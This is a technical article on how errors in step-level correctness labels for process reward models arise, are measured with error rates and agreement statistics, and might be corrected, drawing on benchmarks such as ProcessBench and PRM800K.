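# Label error in step-by-step reasoning supervision: estimating it, correcting it and how much can be tolerated

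## What is a step label, and when is it wrong?

Large language models usually solve mathematics problems by writing out intermediate steps before giving an answer. A process reward model (PRM) is a second model that scores each step, usually by estimating the probability that the step is correct. PRMs are trained on step labels, each of which records whether one step is correct, given the steps before it. A simpler alternative, the outcome reward model, scores the solution as a whole and is trained on whether the final answer matches a reference answer. A program can check a final answer, but no comparable check exists for most intermediate steps, and the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) names getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human work as the central challenge for PRMs.

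Training treats each label as a yes-or-no target. Let yₜ be 1 if the label on step t is "correct" and 0 if it is "wrong", and let rₜ be the PRM's score for that step, between 0 and 1. The usual loss is binary cross-entropy, summed over the steps:

L = −Σₜ [ yₜ log rₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − rₜ) ]

Suppose the PRM gives a sound step a score of 0.9. If the label is "correct", the step adds about 0.11 to the loss. If the label is mistakenly "wrong", the same score adds about 2.30, and training pushes the score down. The score that minimises the average loss is the fraction of steps of that kind that the labelling source marks correct. So the PRM learns to predict the labels, and its scores reflect whether steps are sound only to the extent that the labels do.

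PRMs have two main uses. The first is to choose among many solutions that a language model has written to the same problem, by scoring them all and taking the answer from the highest-scoring one. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplied the step scores to score the whole solution, and its PRM picked a right answer for 78.2% of a representative set of competition problems. The second use is to provide the reward when a language model is trained by reinforcement learning. *MATH-SHEPHERD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gave a reward at the end of every step, and the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Label errors matter differently in the two uses, because reinforcement learning can train the model to produce more of the steps that the PRM overrates.

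### Where the labels come from

Human labellers read a model-written solution and mark its steps. Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 of these marks for a dataset called PRM800K, which few groups can afford to do. Even experts disagree about some steps.

A language model called the completer writes several continuations from a given step, and the step's rollout label depends on how many of them reach the known final answer. Wang and colleagues used this method to label solutions without human annotation.

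A model judge is a language model that is given a solution and asked directly whether each step is correct. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) ran one judge sixteen times on every solution and took the majority vote on each step.

"Rater" here means any of these sources, because error is calculated the same way for a person, a sampling procedure and a judge.

### Correctness, chance of success and usefulness

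A step is correct if it holds up given the problem and the steps before it. In *PROCESSBENCH*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave their annotators examples of typical errors: a miscalculation, an invalid deduction, a misapplied concept, or a missing condition or justification that the argument needs. Deciding whether something needed is missing takes considerable judgement, but none of these errors depends on what comes later. As Xie, Xu and colleagues argue in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), a step's correctness should stay the same whichever model continues the solution.

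*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) defines the quality of a step as the probability that the final answer is right, given the problem and the steps so far. This probability depends on which model continues the solution. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025) reserves the term "value model" for a model that predicts this probability, and points out that a process reward model (PRM) trained on rollout labels is partly a value model.

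A step's correctness doesn't determine its chance of success. A strong completer can notice and repair a wrong step, so that step may still have a high chance of success, while a weak completer can fail even from a correct step. Solutions that reach the right answer contain wrong steps much more often when the problems are hard. Among solutions with a right final answer, experts recruited by Zheng and colleagues found at least one error in 3.5% of those to GSM8K problems and 51.8% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, an Olympiad-level set.

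Some labelling instructions mix the two ideas, covering both whether a step is correct and whether a solver can continue from it to the correct solution. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to find the first "major mistake", defined as either a step with incorrect content or a step that a solver would have to undo before reaching the correct solution.

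It can be reasonable to label a step by its likely outcome. Wang and colleagues define a good step by its potential to lead to the correct answer, because they hold that reasoning exists to reach well-founded outcomes. But a rollout label can accurately estimate the completer's chance of reaching the correct answer and still be wrong about whether the step is correct. If a PRM is supposed to find mistakes, its labels should be judged by the correctness of the step, so a label that passes a mistake is an error even if it accurately predicts the outcome.

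Usefulness is a third property. A step that only restates the question is correct but not useful. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) measure usefulness as progress, which is the chance of success after the step minus the chance before it. In one of their examples, a search procedure chooses between a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising position and a step that raises it by 0.20 from a poorer one. If the procedure ranks steps only by the chance of success after each one, it keeps the harmful step. Progress also depends on which model continues the solution. A very capable model succeeds from almost anywhere, so hardly any step changes its chance of success much.

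Setlur and colleagues go further and doubt that correctness is the right thing to reward at all, because a model in training may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to discover an answer. Their argument doesn't change whether a given step is true, and anyone who wants to use a PRM to locate errors still needs correctness labels.

Some existing datasets mix usefulness into the label. PRM800K's labellers marked a step "positive" if it was correct and made progress, "neutral" if it was correct and easy to verify but did not advance the solution, and "negative" otherwise, even if it was merely unreasonable. When Zheng and colleagues trained a PRM on this data, they merged the positive and neutral marks, which gave them something close to a plain correctness label. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) describes a finer scheme, in which a model judge sorts the steps of right-answer solutions into useful,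 mechanical, redundant, reversion (needless backtracking on sound reasoning) and error. Only "error" means that the step is invalid, so a PRM trained to prefer "useful" steps would mark down many correct ones.

### After the first error

The definition of a correct step refers to the steps before it, so it becomes ambiguous once one of those is wrong. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a solution that computes x = 2 where the true value is 3. Every later line may follow the rules of algebra but use the wrong number. Such a line is correct as a local inference but not as part of a solution to the problem. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes a similar case in Boolean logic, where the second step drops a pair of parentheses and several later steps are valid evaluations of an expression that differs from the one in the problem.

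Many datasets label steps only up to the first error, which avoids the question of how to label the later ones. Their key quantity is the first-error position, which is the index of the earliest wrong step, or "none" if every step is correct. Lightman and colleagues also stopped there to keep human labelling cheap and to make the comparison with outcome supervision cleaner, since process supervision then adds only the location of the first error in a flawed solution. Zhang and colleagues deleted all steps after the first error from their rollout data so that those steps wouldn't interfere with training the PRM.

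Uesato and colleagues kept the steps after the first error and labelled them all "incorrect", so each label shows whether the solution is correct up to that point rather than whether that step alone is correct. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) make this explicit in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* by labelling prefixes of a solution instead of single steps. Once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix does too.

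Both conventions suit solutions that never recover from an error. Recent reasoning models often correct their own mistakes, so sound steps can follow a bad one. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested three public PRMs on solutions that all ended in the right answer. The PRMs classified 98%, 93% and 79% of the error-free solutions as correct, but only 88%, 59% and 27% of those that contained an error and then repaired it. The paper's labelling rule counts a later step as wrong if it builds on the error, and as correct if it fixes the error or starts afresh without one. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, has a similar rule based on whether the later step's reasoning relies on the earlier error as a premise. These rules are sensible, but raters must trace dependencies between steps to apply them, which adds another source of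 label error.

### Two meanings of "without ground truth"

Papers on PRMs often advertise training "without ground truth", and the phrase covers two quite different situations.

In the milder case, researchers know the final answer to each problem but not which steps are correct. *FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts with crude labels, marking every step correct if the final answer is right and wrong if it isn't. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that writes out step judgements but is rewarded only for predicting the outcome. Rollout labels also belong to this case, since they need a known answer to check against.

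In the harder case, the reference final answer is missing too. Rahman and colleagues produce their sixteen-vote labels without one. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) also uses no reference answer. Its training signal comes from the probabilities that a language model assigns to "correct" and "incorrect" marks placed between the steps.

A known final answer provides a one-sided check on a rater. If the reference answer is right, a solution that reaches a different answer must contain an error, so a rater that passes every step has made at least one mistake. A right final answer guarantees much less about the steps, as the Omni-MATH figure above shows. When neither the final answer nor whether each step is correct is known, the only evidence about a rater is how its labels compare with those of other raters, or with its own on another try. The phrase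 also describes only training, since the FreePRM, ScalePRM and unsupervised groups all tested their finished PRMs on labels from human experts.

### Two error rates and a base rate

A rater's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong steps that the rater labels correct, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct steps that the rater labels wrong. Both errors occur predictably in FreePRM's starting labels, which mark a solution's correct opening steps as wrong whenever its final answer is wrong, and mark any wrong step as correct whenever the final answer is right.

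The acceptance gap, J, combines the two rates:

J = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate

Youden's J is the difference between the fraction of correct steps a rater accepts and the fraction of wrong steps the same rater accepts. A perfect rater has J = 1. At J = 0 the rater accepts correct and wrong steps equally often, so the labels carry no information about whether a step is correct.

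The base rate is the share of steps in the data that are truly correct. It depends on the data, not the rater, but it affects how likely a label is to be right. Suppose the base rate is 0.8, the false acceptance rate is 0.4 and the false rejection rate is 0.05, so that J is 0.55. Out of 1,000 steps, 800 are correct, and the rater accepts 760 of them and rejects 40. Of the 200 wrong steps, the rater accepts 80 and rejects 120. So 760 of the 840 steps labelled correct (90.5%) are correct, as are 40 of the 160 labelled wrong (25%). If the material were harder and only half the steps were correct, a rater with the same error rates would produce labels for which these shares were 70.4% and 7.7%.

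| | Base rate 0.8 | Base rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps labelled correct | 84% | 67.5% |
| Share of "correct" labels that are right | 90.5% | 70.4% |
| Share of steps labelled "wrong" that are truly correct | 25% | 7.7% |
| Share of all labels that are mistaken | 12% | 22.5% |
| Acceptance gap J | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Although the rater has not changed, "correct" labels are now much less trustworthy and "wrong" labels much more trustworthy. In general, the share of steps labelled correct equals the false acceptance rate plus J times the base rate. Accuracy also depends on the base rate, which makes it a poor guide to the quality of a rater. At a base rate of 0.8, a rater that accepts every step is right 80% of the time but has a J of zero.

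The base rate of correct steps varies between datasets, partly because they treat the steps after the first error differently. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct, even though only about 14% of the solutions end in a right answer. Labelling mostly stopped at the first wrong step, so a flawed solution typically contributed several correct steps and one wrong one. If the first error in a ten-step solution is at step four, stopping there means that three of the four labels are "correct", or 75%. Counting the remaining six steps as wrong lowers the figure to 30%.

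The meaning of "positive" also varies between papers. Xie and colleagues call a wrong step that receives a high reward a false positive, which is a false acceptance. Lightman and colleagues use the term for a whole solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning. Jia and colleagues assign the value 1 to a prefix that contains an error, so their false positive would be a false rejection. Yang and colleagues report precision and recall with correct steps as the positive class. For a PRM trained on PRM800K, their recall of 0.963 means a false rejection rate of 3.7%, and their precision of 0.640 means that 36% of the steps it accepted were wrong. Calculating the false acceptance rate from that precision also requires the base rate.

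### The ProcessBench task

The most common benchmark for PRMs and model judges is ProcessBench, which Zheng and colleagues built from 3,400 model-written solutions to problems ranging from grade school to Olympiad level. Human experts marked the first wrong step in each solution, if there was one. The system being tested must return the position of that step, counting from zero, or −1 if it finds every step correct. The experts found errors in 2,221 solutions and none in the other 1,179. A solution with a wrong step counts as flawed even if its final answer is right.

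The benchmark's headline number, F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

F1 = 2 × A(flawed) × A(flawless) / (A(flawed) + A(flawless))

A(flawed) is the share of flawed solutions for which the system identifies exactly the right step, and A(flawless) is the share of flawless solutions that it passes. The F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller of the two. Zhang and colleagues trained a PRM on the Math-Shepherd rollout data and tested it on the Omni-MATH portion of the benchmark, where it passed 95.0% of the flawless solutions and found the error in 4.0% of the flawed ones. The ordinary average of those figures is 49.5, but the F1 is 7.7. Papers usually report the mean of the F1 scores on the benchmark's four portions. These scores can't be compared with the F1 that Yang and colleagues report, which is computed from precision and recall over single steps.

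The task is also harder than step-by-step accuracy suggests, because one wrong label at any step up to and including the first error makes the rater's answer for the whole solution wrong. If the rater from the worked example makes mistakes independently from step to step, it passes a flawless eight-step solution only 66% of the time, because it must avoid eight false rejections. It locates an error at the fourth step 51% of the time, because it must accept three good steps and then reject the bad one. Its F1 on a test made of these two kinds of solution would be about 58, although 88% of its step labels are right at a base rate of 0.8. With the same error rates, it would pass only 46% of flawless fifteen-step solutions.

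## Do human labellers agree on which steps are wrong, and is disagreement error?

ProcessBench uses the first-error position chosen by human experts as the correct answer, and PRM800K uses human labels as training data. Both depend on people being able to recognise a wrong step. They nearly always can on routine problems, but on hard ones even people with doctoral-level mathematics often disagree about which step is wrong. A majority vote can correct one person's mistake, but it is a poor way to settle a disagreement over how much explanation a proof needs.

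### How people labelled PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues showed their labellers a problem, its correct final answer and a model-written solution. They included the final answer because it can help labellers sort out their own misunderstandings, but withheld the reference solution because it might bias labellers towards one route to the answer. In the second phase, which produced about 95% of the labels, labellers stopped at the first step they marked negative.

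The three marks left some room for interpretation. The labelling instructions reserved "neutral" for sound steps that made no progress, but the paper's main text describes it as a mark for ambiguous steps, which are subtly misleading, or technically valid but poor suggestions. A labeller following the instructions might well have marked a subtly misleading step negative. The team kept the neutral mark so that it could decide later how to treat ambiguous steps, and its PRM was best at choosing solutions when neutral counted as positive.

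Before the second phase, every labeller worked through 30 quality-control problems. Researchers had already decided which steps in these problems could reasonably be called incorrect, and the team admitted only labellers who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. It then mixed 10 to 20 more of these problems into each of the ten rounds of data collection, removed labellers whose quality fell too far, and wrote teaching material about common mistakes.

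The paper's only accuracy figure for its labellers is the 75% threshold, which was a minimum for admission, not an error rate for PRM800K. Most labellers may have done much better, and the figure doesn't separate false acceptances from false rejections. The solutions they labelled were also harder to judge than average, because the team mostly picked ones with a wrong final answer but a high score from its best PRM at the time. Seeing that the final answer is wrong should keep a labeller from marking every step of a flawed solution correct, but the labeller can still mark the wrong step as the error.

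### What ProcessBench's experts agreed on

Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise, who first had to complete a tutorial and pass an examination. The annotators still hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, which made them slower and less accurate. The team therefore gave them the reference solutions that Lightman and colleagues had chosen to withhold.

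Three experts independently marked each solution. If they did not all choose the same position for the first error, the team added a fourth expert and, if needed, a fifth, until three agreed. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three of the five experts agreed. The table gives results for the remaining solutions. MATH is a set of competition problems, and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH are harder.

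| Portion | Flawed: first three agreed | Flawed: five experts needed | Flawless: first three agreed | Flawless: five experts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 12.1% | 95.9% | 0.5% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 16.2% | 91.9% | 3.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 23.1% | 85.0% | 5.9% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 26.6% | 80.1% | 6.2% |

Experts can be expected to agree less on flawed solutions than on flawless ones. Those who find no error all give the same answer, "none", while those who find one must choose a step, and the flawed Omni-MATH solutions have between eight and nine steps on average. Two experts who notice the same mistake but attribute it to neighbouring steps count as disagreeing. Still, agreement on flawed solutions falls by 19 percentage points from GSM8K to Omni-MATH, and the longer solutions probably explain only part of that.

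The percentages also leave out the discarded solutions. Across the whole benchmark, the first three experts agreed on 66% of the solutions that the team kept. They must have disagreed on almost all of the discarded ones, so including those lowers the figure to about 46%.

Random slips alone don't explain these numbers. Some solutions seem to have been clear to nearly every expert, while others divided the experts badly. Suppose that every expert had the same independent chance of picking the right position in a flawed Omni-MATH solution, and that wrong picks never coincided. A chance of about 0.76 would reproduce the 47.8% in the table, but only 17% of the kept solutions would then need a fifth expert, and the team would discard only about 10% of solutions. In fact, 26.6% of the kept solutions needed a fifth expert, and the team discarded about 30% of solutions over all four portions.

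Discarding the solutions that divided the experts makes the remaining set easier than the original. Zheng and colleagues report only one overall discard rate, but the agreement figures suggest that flawed solutions to hard problems were discarded most often. A model judge's error rates are therefore likely to be lower on ProcessBench than on a fresh, unfiltered batch of solutions to the same problems. Some disagreement also remains in the filtered set. In more than a quarter of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that were kept, two of the five experts disagreed with the recorded label.

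### Agreement on other tasks

Studies of agreement usually report kappa, which discounts the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several raters on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar statistic on the same scale.

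Kappa can be low even for useful raters. Suppose two raters make mistakes independently, each with the error rates from the earlier worked example, a false acceptance rate of 0.4 and a false rejection rate of 0.05. If 80% of steps are correct, each rater labels 88% of steps accurately, and the two agree on 83% of steps. They would agree on 73% by chance, so their kappa is only 0.36.

The highest agreement figures come from simple tasks. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, asked people with no special expertise to find the first mistake in model-written solutions to four kinds of puzzle, including sorting words alphabetically and multi-step arithmetic. At least three people marked each solution, and Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.979 to 0.998. The team had chosen puzzles in which mistakes would be unambiguous. In one example,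 a step that should list the sorted words leaves one out.

Agreement is a little lower for mathematics problems. In *MathDebugger*, Liang, Qiang and colleagues (2025) had science and engineering graduate students judge whether whole answers, rather than individual steps, were correct. Fleiss' kappa was 0.87 for problems derived from GSM8K and 0.76 for those derived from MATH. The team excluded annotators whose accuracy against the adjudicated labels fell below 90%.

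Agreement was much worse on single steps of university-level proofs. *NATURALPROVER* (Welleck, Liu and colleagues, 2022) asked mathematics students to judge proofs written by models of the GPT-3 generation. Fleiss' kappa over all the questions was 0.24. The students agreed fairly or moderately well on broad types of error, but less well on whether a step was correct and whether it was useful. The correctness question gave them more ways to disagree, because it offered two answers besides "yes" and "no": "cannot determine", for a step that makes valid progress from an invalid earlier one, and "meaningless step". The students had also had only half an hour of training.

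*PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) reports kappa separately for each kind of step in a system that answers questions by searching for documents. Kappa was 0.82 for final answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for intermediate reasoning. These figures don't measure agreement among people, because both raters were language models (QwQ-32B and Claude Opus 4.7). The research team also checked 50 solutions by hand and agreed with QwQ-32B on 84% of steps. The 0.12 is imprecise because reasoning steps made up only a tenth of a 500-item sample. Both models also followed a rubric that marked a step bad unless it contributed something new. Kim and colleagues attribute the low figure to this rubric, because judging whether reasoning provides "new useful information" is subjective. That judgement is more about usefulness than correctness.

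### Hard proofs

Newer benchmarks use harder problems and stricter rules. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) built *Hard2Verify* from 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent Olympiad-level problems, most of them open-ended. Labelling the 1,860 steps took over 500 hours. The team revised its instructions during a pilot study, gave annotators the official solutions, and put every label through three rounds of human review. A step passes only if it is true, correctly applies every result it uses, and does not follow from an earlier mistake. By this standard, 58% of the steps were correct.

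The paper describes the review rounds as agreement checks but gives no rate of initial agreement. Review can make labels consistent without showing how often two experts would have chosen the same label independently. The annotators of *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) worked even less independently, because they could see models' assessments and first-error predictions alongside each proof. They were instructed not to trust these by default, but a suggested error location can still lead two annotators to mark the same step.

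Some evidence about where experts differ comes from the grading of whole proofs. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), experts graded proofs from 0 to 7 and discussed any pair of grades more than a point apart. They had to agree exactly on which proofs deserved 0 and which deserved 7. Small differences remained at first for the grades in between, which the paper attributes to ambiguities in natural-language proofs and to subjective judgement, even with a marking scheme.

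### Why labellers disagree

Some disagreement comes from slips. In *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o insert errors into correct solutions from PRM800K, so they knew where the errors were. Volunteers with bachelor's degrees scored 83.8 out of 100 on a measure based on F1, and 96.2 on the solutions with no inserted error. Errors in the answer key explain part of the shortfall, since human checkers judged just over 92% of a sample of the altered solutions to be correctly altered. But some of the volunteers' mistakes must have been oversights that they would have admitted if shown the error.

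People also seem to overlook errors more often than they imagine them. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), two experts checked texts for contradictions separately, then discussed the cases where they differed. They came to agree on nearly all of them, and 69.3% of the changed labels went from "no contradiction" to "contradiction". The task wasn't mathematical, and one expert may sometimes have deferred to the other. Still, the same asymmetry is plausible for proofs, because a reader who finds an error can point to it.

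Missing expertise, by contrast, leads labellers to repeat the same mistakes. A labeller who doesn't know a theorem's conditions can't notice when a step violates them. Reference solutions help, as Zheng and colleagues found, but Lightman and colleagues worried that labellers may reject a valid method because it differs from the official one. If several labellers do this, they will agree on a wrong label.

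Unclear step boundaries can make labellers disagree even when they understand the mathematics equally well. Some models break a solution into many fragments, and others put several inferences in one paragraph. Zheng and colleagues had a language model redraw the boundaries before the experts started labelling. Even then, labellers may disagree about which step is wrong when a solution introduces a false assumption in one step and first uses it in the next. For such cases, Liang and colleagues told their annotators to label the earliest point that invalidates the solution and ignore later mistakes that follow from it. They left out answers with several independent errors that nobody could reliably order.

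The hardest disagreements to resolve are over how much justification a step needs. Welleck and colleagues give this example of a step that skips too much: x is an integer that is not a multiple of 3, so x³ leaves remainder 1 or 8 when divided by 9. The conclusion is true, and writing x as 3k + 1 or 3k − 1 and expanding the cube proves it in a line, but the step omits that line. An experienced reader will supply it without noticing, while an examiner may take off a mark, though neither has misunderstood the mathematics.

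Textbooks often leave out such lines. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026) used language models to find implicit or missing steps in textbook proofs and turn them into separate exercises. They kept 174,431 of these exercises, alongside 205,861 records of the textbooks' own propositions and proofs. A model decided what counted as a gap, so the exercise count is only a rough guide, but many proofs that mathematicians accept would lose marks under the rules of *Hard2Verify*.

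Labellers who agree about every line of a proof can also mark different first errors because they differ in strictness. *AdvancedMathBench* tells annotators to record every relevant issue up to the first fatal error and not to stop at the first minor defect. If step 3 of a proof omits a small justification and step 7 makes a false claim, a labeller following that rule marks step 7 as the fatal error, while one who stops at any defect marks step 3.

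### Ways of learning from disagreement

Researchers working on language and images have long debated how to handle such differences. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that much of what researchers treat as noise is plausible variation between people, and that they should account for it when collecting data and when training and evaluating models. Methods based on this view differ in what they keep from the individual votes.

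The simplest way to use disagreement is to train on the distribution of votes. If three of five labellers accept a step, the target is a "soft label" of 0.6 instead of 1. In *Human Uncertainty Makes Classification More Robust*, Peterson and colleagues (2019) collected about 50 judgements for each of 10,000 photographs. Classifiers they trained on these distributions performed better on unfamiliar images than classifiers trained on single labels.

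Step labels rarely come with 50 votes. A share of 0.6 estimated from five votes has a standard error of about 0.22, so it is a poor estimate of the share in a larger group. ProcessBench's shares are even harder to interpret, because the team stopped collecting votes as soon as three experts agreed. The survey *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma and colleagues, 2021) compared training methods on many datasets and found that soft labels alone worked best when each item had many judgements from good annotators. Human step labels don't meet that condition, and on datasets like that, combining soft labels with a single agreed label generally gave the most accurate predictions.

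Another method models each annotator separately. Davani and colleagues (2022), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, trained a network with a shared body and a separate output, or head, for each annotator. On hate speech and emotion data, it did as well as or better than a network trained on majority votes, and the spread among the heads gave a measure of uncertainty. For step labels, this method could capture one expert's habit of rejecting unexplained claims. It could not predict random slips, and it would learn mistakes caused by a gap in someone's knowledge as readily as it would learn a considered standard. It also needs many labels from each person and a record of who gave each one, and anyone using the PRM must decide which head's output to use.

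A more economical approach models each annotator's bias with only a few numbers. In one simple version, the network gives step x a shared score s(x), and each labeller j has a leniency bⱼ:

probability that j accepts x = σ(s(x) + bⱼ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. For a step with a shared score of 1, a lenient labeller with b = 1 accepts with probability 0.88, and a strict one with b = −1.5 accepts with probability 0.38. After training, the PRM uses the shared score and ignores the leniencies. Modelling leniency this way suits justification standards well, since each labeller's standard plausibly acts as a personal threshold. But adding a constant to every shared score and subtracting it from every leniency leaves all the predictions unchanged. So we can estimate from the votes which labellers are stricter than others, but we have to decide separately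 how strict a labeller should be.

The Learning With Disagreements shared task, a competition for such methods, ran for the third time in 2025. Teams predicted either the distribution of votes on an item or the label that each annotator gave. The four datasets covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and inference between sentences, so the results provide little direct evidence about mathematics. But the inference dataset, VariErr, has a design that suits proofs. Its annotators explained their labels and then judged whether each explanation was valid, which helps to distinguish a mistake from a second reasonable reading.

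### When does a 3-to-2 vote deserve a soft target?

A strong objection to using any of these methods on step labels is that most mathematical steps are either true or false, whereas people can reasonably differ over whether a remark is sarcastic. If a solution claims that 17 × 6 = 112, the claim is false even if three out of five labellers accept it. A target of 0.6 would then teach the PRM to give partial credit to a mistake. The near-perfect agreement that Tyen and colleagues found also suggests that people give the same answer when a step is easy to check and the question is clear.

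On this view, each step has one true label and the votes are evidence about it, but the vote share summarises that evidence poorly. Suppose five labellers have the error rates used above, 0.4 for false acceptance and 0.05 for false rejection, and make their mistakes independently. Three accept a step and two reject it. This split is much more likely if the step is wrong, which requires three false acceptances, than if it is correct, which requires two false rejections. At a base rate of 0.8, the probability that the step is correct is 0.27, so the majority label of 1 and the soft label of 0.6 are both too high. Latent-class models apply the same reasoning when the error rates are unknown, and they also assume one true label.

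When labellers disagree because of slips or gaps in knowledge, resolving the vote is better than averaging it. This is easier in mathematics than in most subjects. If two of five labellers call a step wrong, they can state the error they found and the other three can check it. The step is then labelled "wrong" if the objection is right and "correct" if it rests on a misreading. When nobody has time for this, a probability such as 0.27 is a defensible target, but it expresses doubt about a fact and should move towards 0 or 1 as evidence comes in.

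A 3-to-2 split over where a mistake occurs needs a different correction. Suppose all five labellers see the same mistake, but three place it at step 4 and two at step 5. Averaging their labels gives step 4 a correctness target of 0.4, as if the mathematics were in doubt. Labelling prefixes of the solution, as Jia and colleagues do, preserves more of the agreement. Three of the five labellers say that an error has occurred by step 4, and all five say so by step 5.

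The objection is weakest for steps like the one about x³. The conclusion is either true or false, but whether the written argument is complete depends on its intended reader. Formal proof software would reject the gap, but whoever translated the argument into formal language would probably fill it in first. If five competent labellers read the step carefully and still split 3 to 2, the 0.6 reflects a real difference in whether such readers accept the step as written.

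Even then, the soft target may cause harm when a solution's score is the product of its step scores. Five true but terse steps with scores of 0.6 bring a sound solution down to 0.08, below a solution with one step at 0.1 and the rest at 1. A PRM trained this way would penalise brevity more heavily than a likely error.

Collecting more votes won't settle which standard the PRM should apply. Anahtarci (2026), in *NL-PAC*, proves a limit of this kind for labels from a language model. Suppose two readings of an instruction call for different labels on a share D of the items, and the labels look the same whichever reading the instruction's author intended. With only two possible labels, any prediction on a disputed item is right under one reading and wrong under the other. The learner's error rates under the two readings therefore add up to at least D, so one of them is at least D/2, however many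 labels the learner sees. If strict and lenient standards differ on 10% of steps, the error rate under one of them is at least 5%. The paper's guarantees concern a particular model and prompt, and Anahtarci cautions that extending them to human readers would need separate evidence, but the argument about two readings doesn't depend on who does the labelling.

Better instructions can remove at least some of the ambiguity. In Anahtarci's experiment with a small language model, one wording of a prompt gave a measurable floor and a paraphrase gave none. For human step labels, the obvious change is to ask separately whether the claim is true, whether it follows from what came before, and whether the solution explains enough for a stated reader. The first two questions should each get a single label, with disputes settled by checking. There is a good case for a soft label only on the third.

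## How do labels from sampled continuations go wrong?

A program assigns rollout labels by comparing final answers, without judging the step itself, so human labellers' disagreements over justification and step boundaries don't arise. But the labels depend on how well the completer does after the step, which causes different kinds of errors.

### From continuations to a label

The method comes from *MATH-SHEPHERD*. To label one step, Wang and colleagues give the completer the problem and the solution up to and including that step. They sample K continuations, each of which runs to a final answer, and count how many of those answers match the reference. If s of them match, the step can get either of two labels:

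hard label = 1 if s ≥ 1, otherwise 0

soft label = s / K

The procedure repeats this for each step, so a ten-step solution with K = 8 takes 80 continuations. Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions this way, using a 7-billion-parameter completer and K = 8. They trained on hard labels, mostly for convenience, and their PRM chose solutions about equally well with hard or soft labels. Zhang and colleagues also found little difference between the two on unfiltered data.

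Zhang and colleagues tested stricter rules for calling a step correct, raising the required share of successful continuations from 1/8 to 7/8 on three million samples. As the cut-off rose, the resulting PRMs got worse both at choosing among eight solutions and at finding errors on ProcessBench. The researchers therefore recommend accepting a step if any continuation succeeds.

Another rule compares the success rate after a step with the rate before it. Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation*, use it to train models to write software tests that expose bugs. They accept a step if the success rate after it is at least 0.9 times the rate before it, except at the start of a solution or after a prefix with no successes. This measures progress more than correctness, and it is sensitive to chance. Suppose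 the completer's chance of success is 0.5 both before and after a sound step. With eight continuations sampled at each point, fewer succeed after the step than before it about 40% of the time, and the rule then rejects the step.

### What more continuations can and cannot fix

If the completer succeeds from a step with probability p, the hard label is "correct" with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K

If the completer recovers from a wrong step 20% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds is 83%, so the step will probably be labeled correct. A correct step in a hard problem can also be mislabeled. If the completer succeeds from it only 10% of the time, there is a 43% chance that all eight continuations fail and the step is labeled wrong.

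| Continuations (K) | Wrong step, p = 0.2: chance of the label "correct" | Correct step, p = 0.1: chance of the label "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 90% |
| 4 | 59% | 66% |
| 8 | 83% | 43% |
| 16 | 97% | 19% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 0.1% |

As the number of sampled continuations, K, grows, the hard label becomes "correct" for every step from which the completer can reach the correct answer. The false rejection rate therefore falls towards the share of correct steps from which the completer can never succeed, while the false acceptance rate rises towards the share of wrong steps from which it can recover.

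Soft labels don't have this drift, but as K grows they converge to 0.2 for the wrong step and 0.1 for the correct one, so no cut-off can classify both steps correctly. Extra sampling reduces the standard error of the wrong step's label from 0.14 at K = 8 to 0.05 at K = 64, but this only makes it more certain that the wrong step gets the higher label.

Whether a larger K improves hard labels overall depends on the mix of steps. Suppose the completer never recovers from half of the wrong steps and recovers from the other half 20% of the time, while it succeeds 70% of the time from nine-tenths of the correct steps and 10% of the time from the rest. The acceptance gap J is then 0.54 with one continuation, 0.66 with two, 0.63 with four, 0.54 with eight and 0.50 with 64. In this example, the best K is small, and sampling more continuations than that makes the labels worse.

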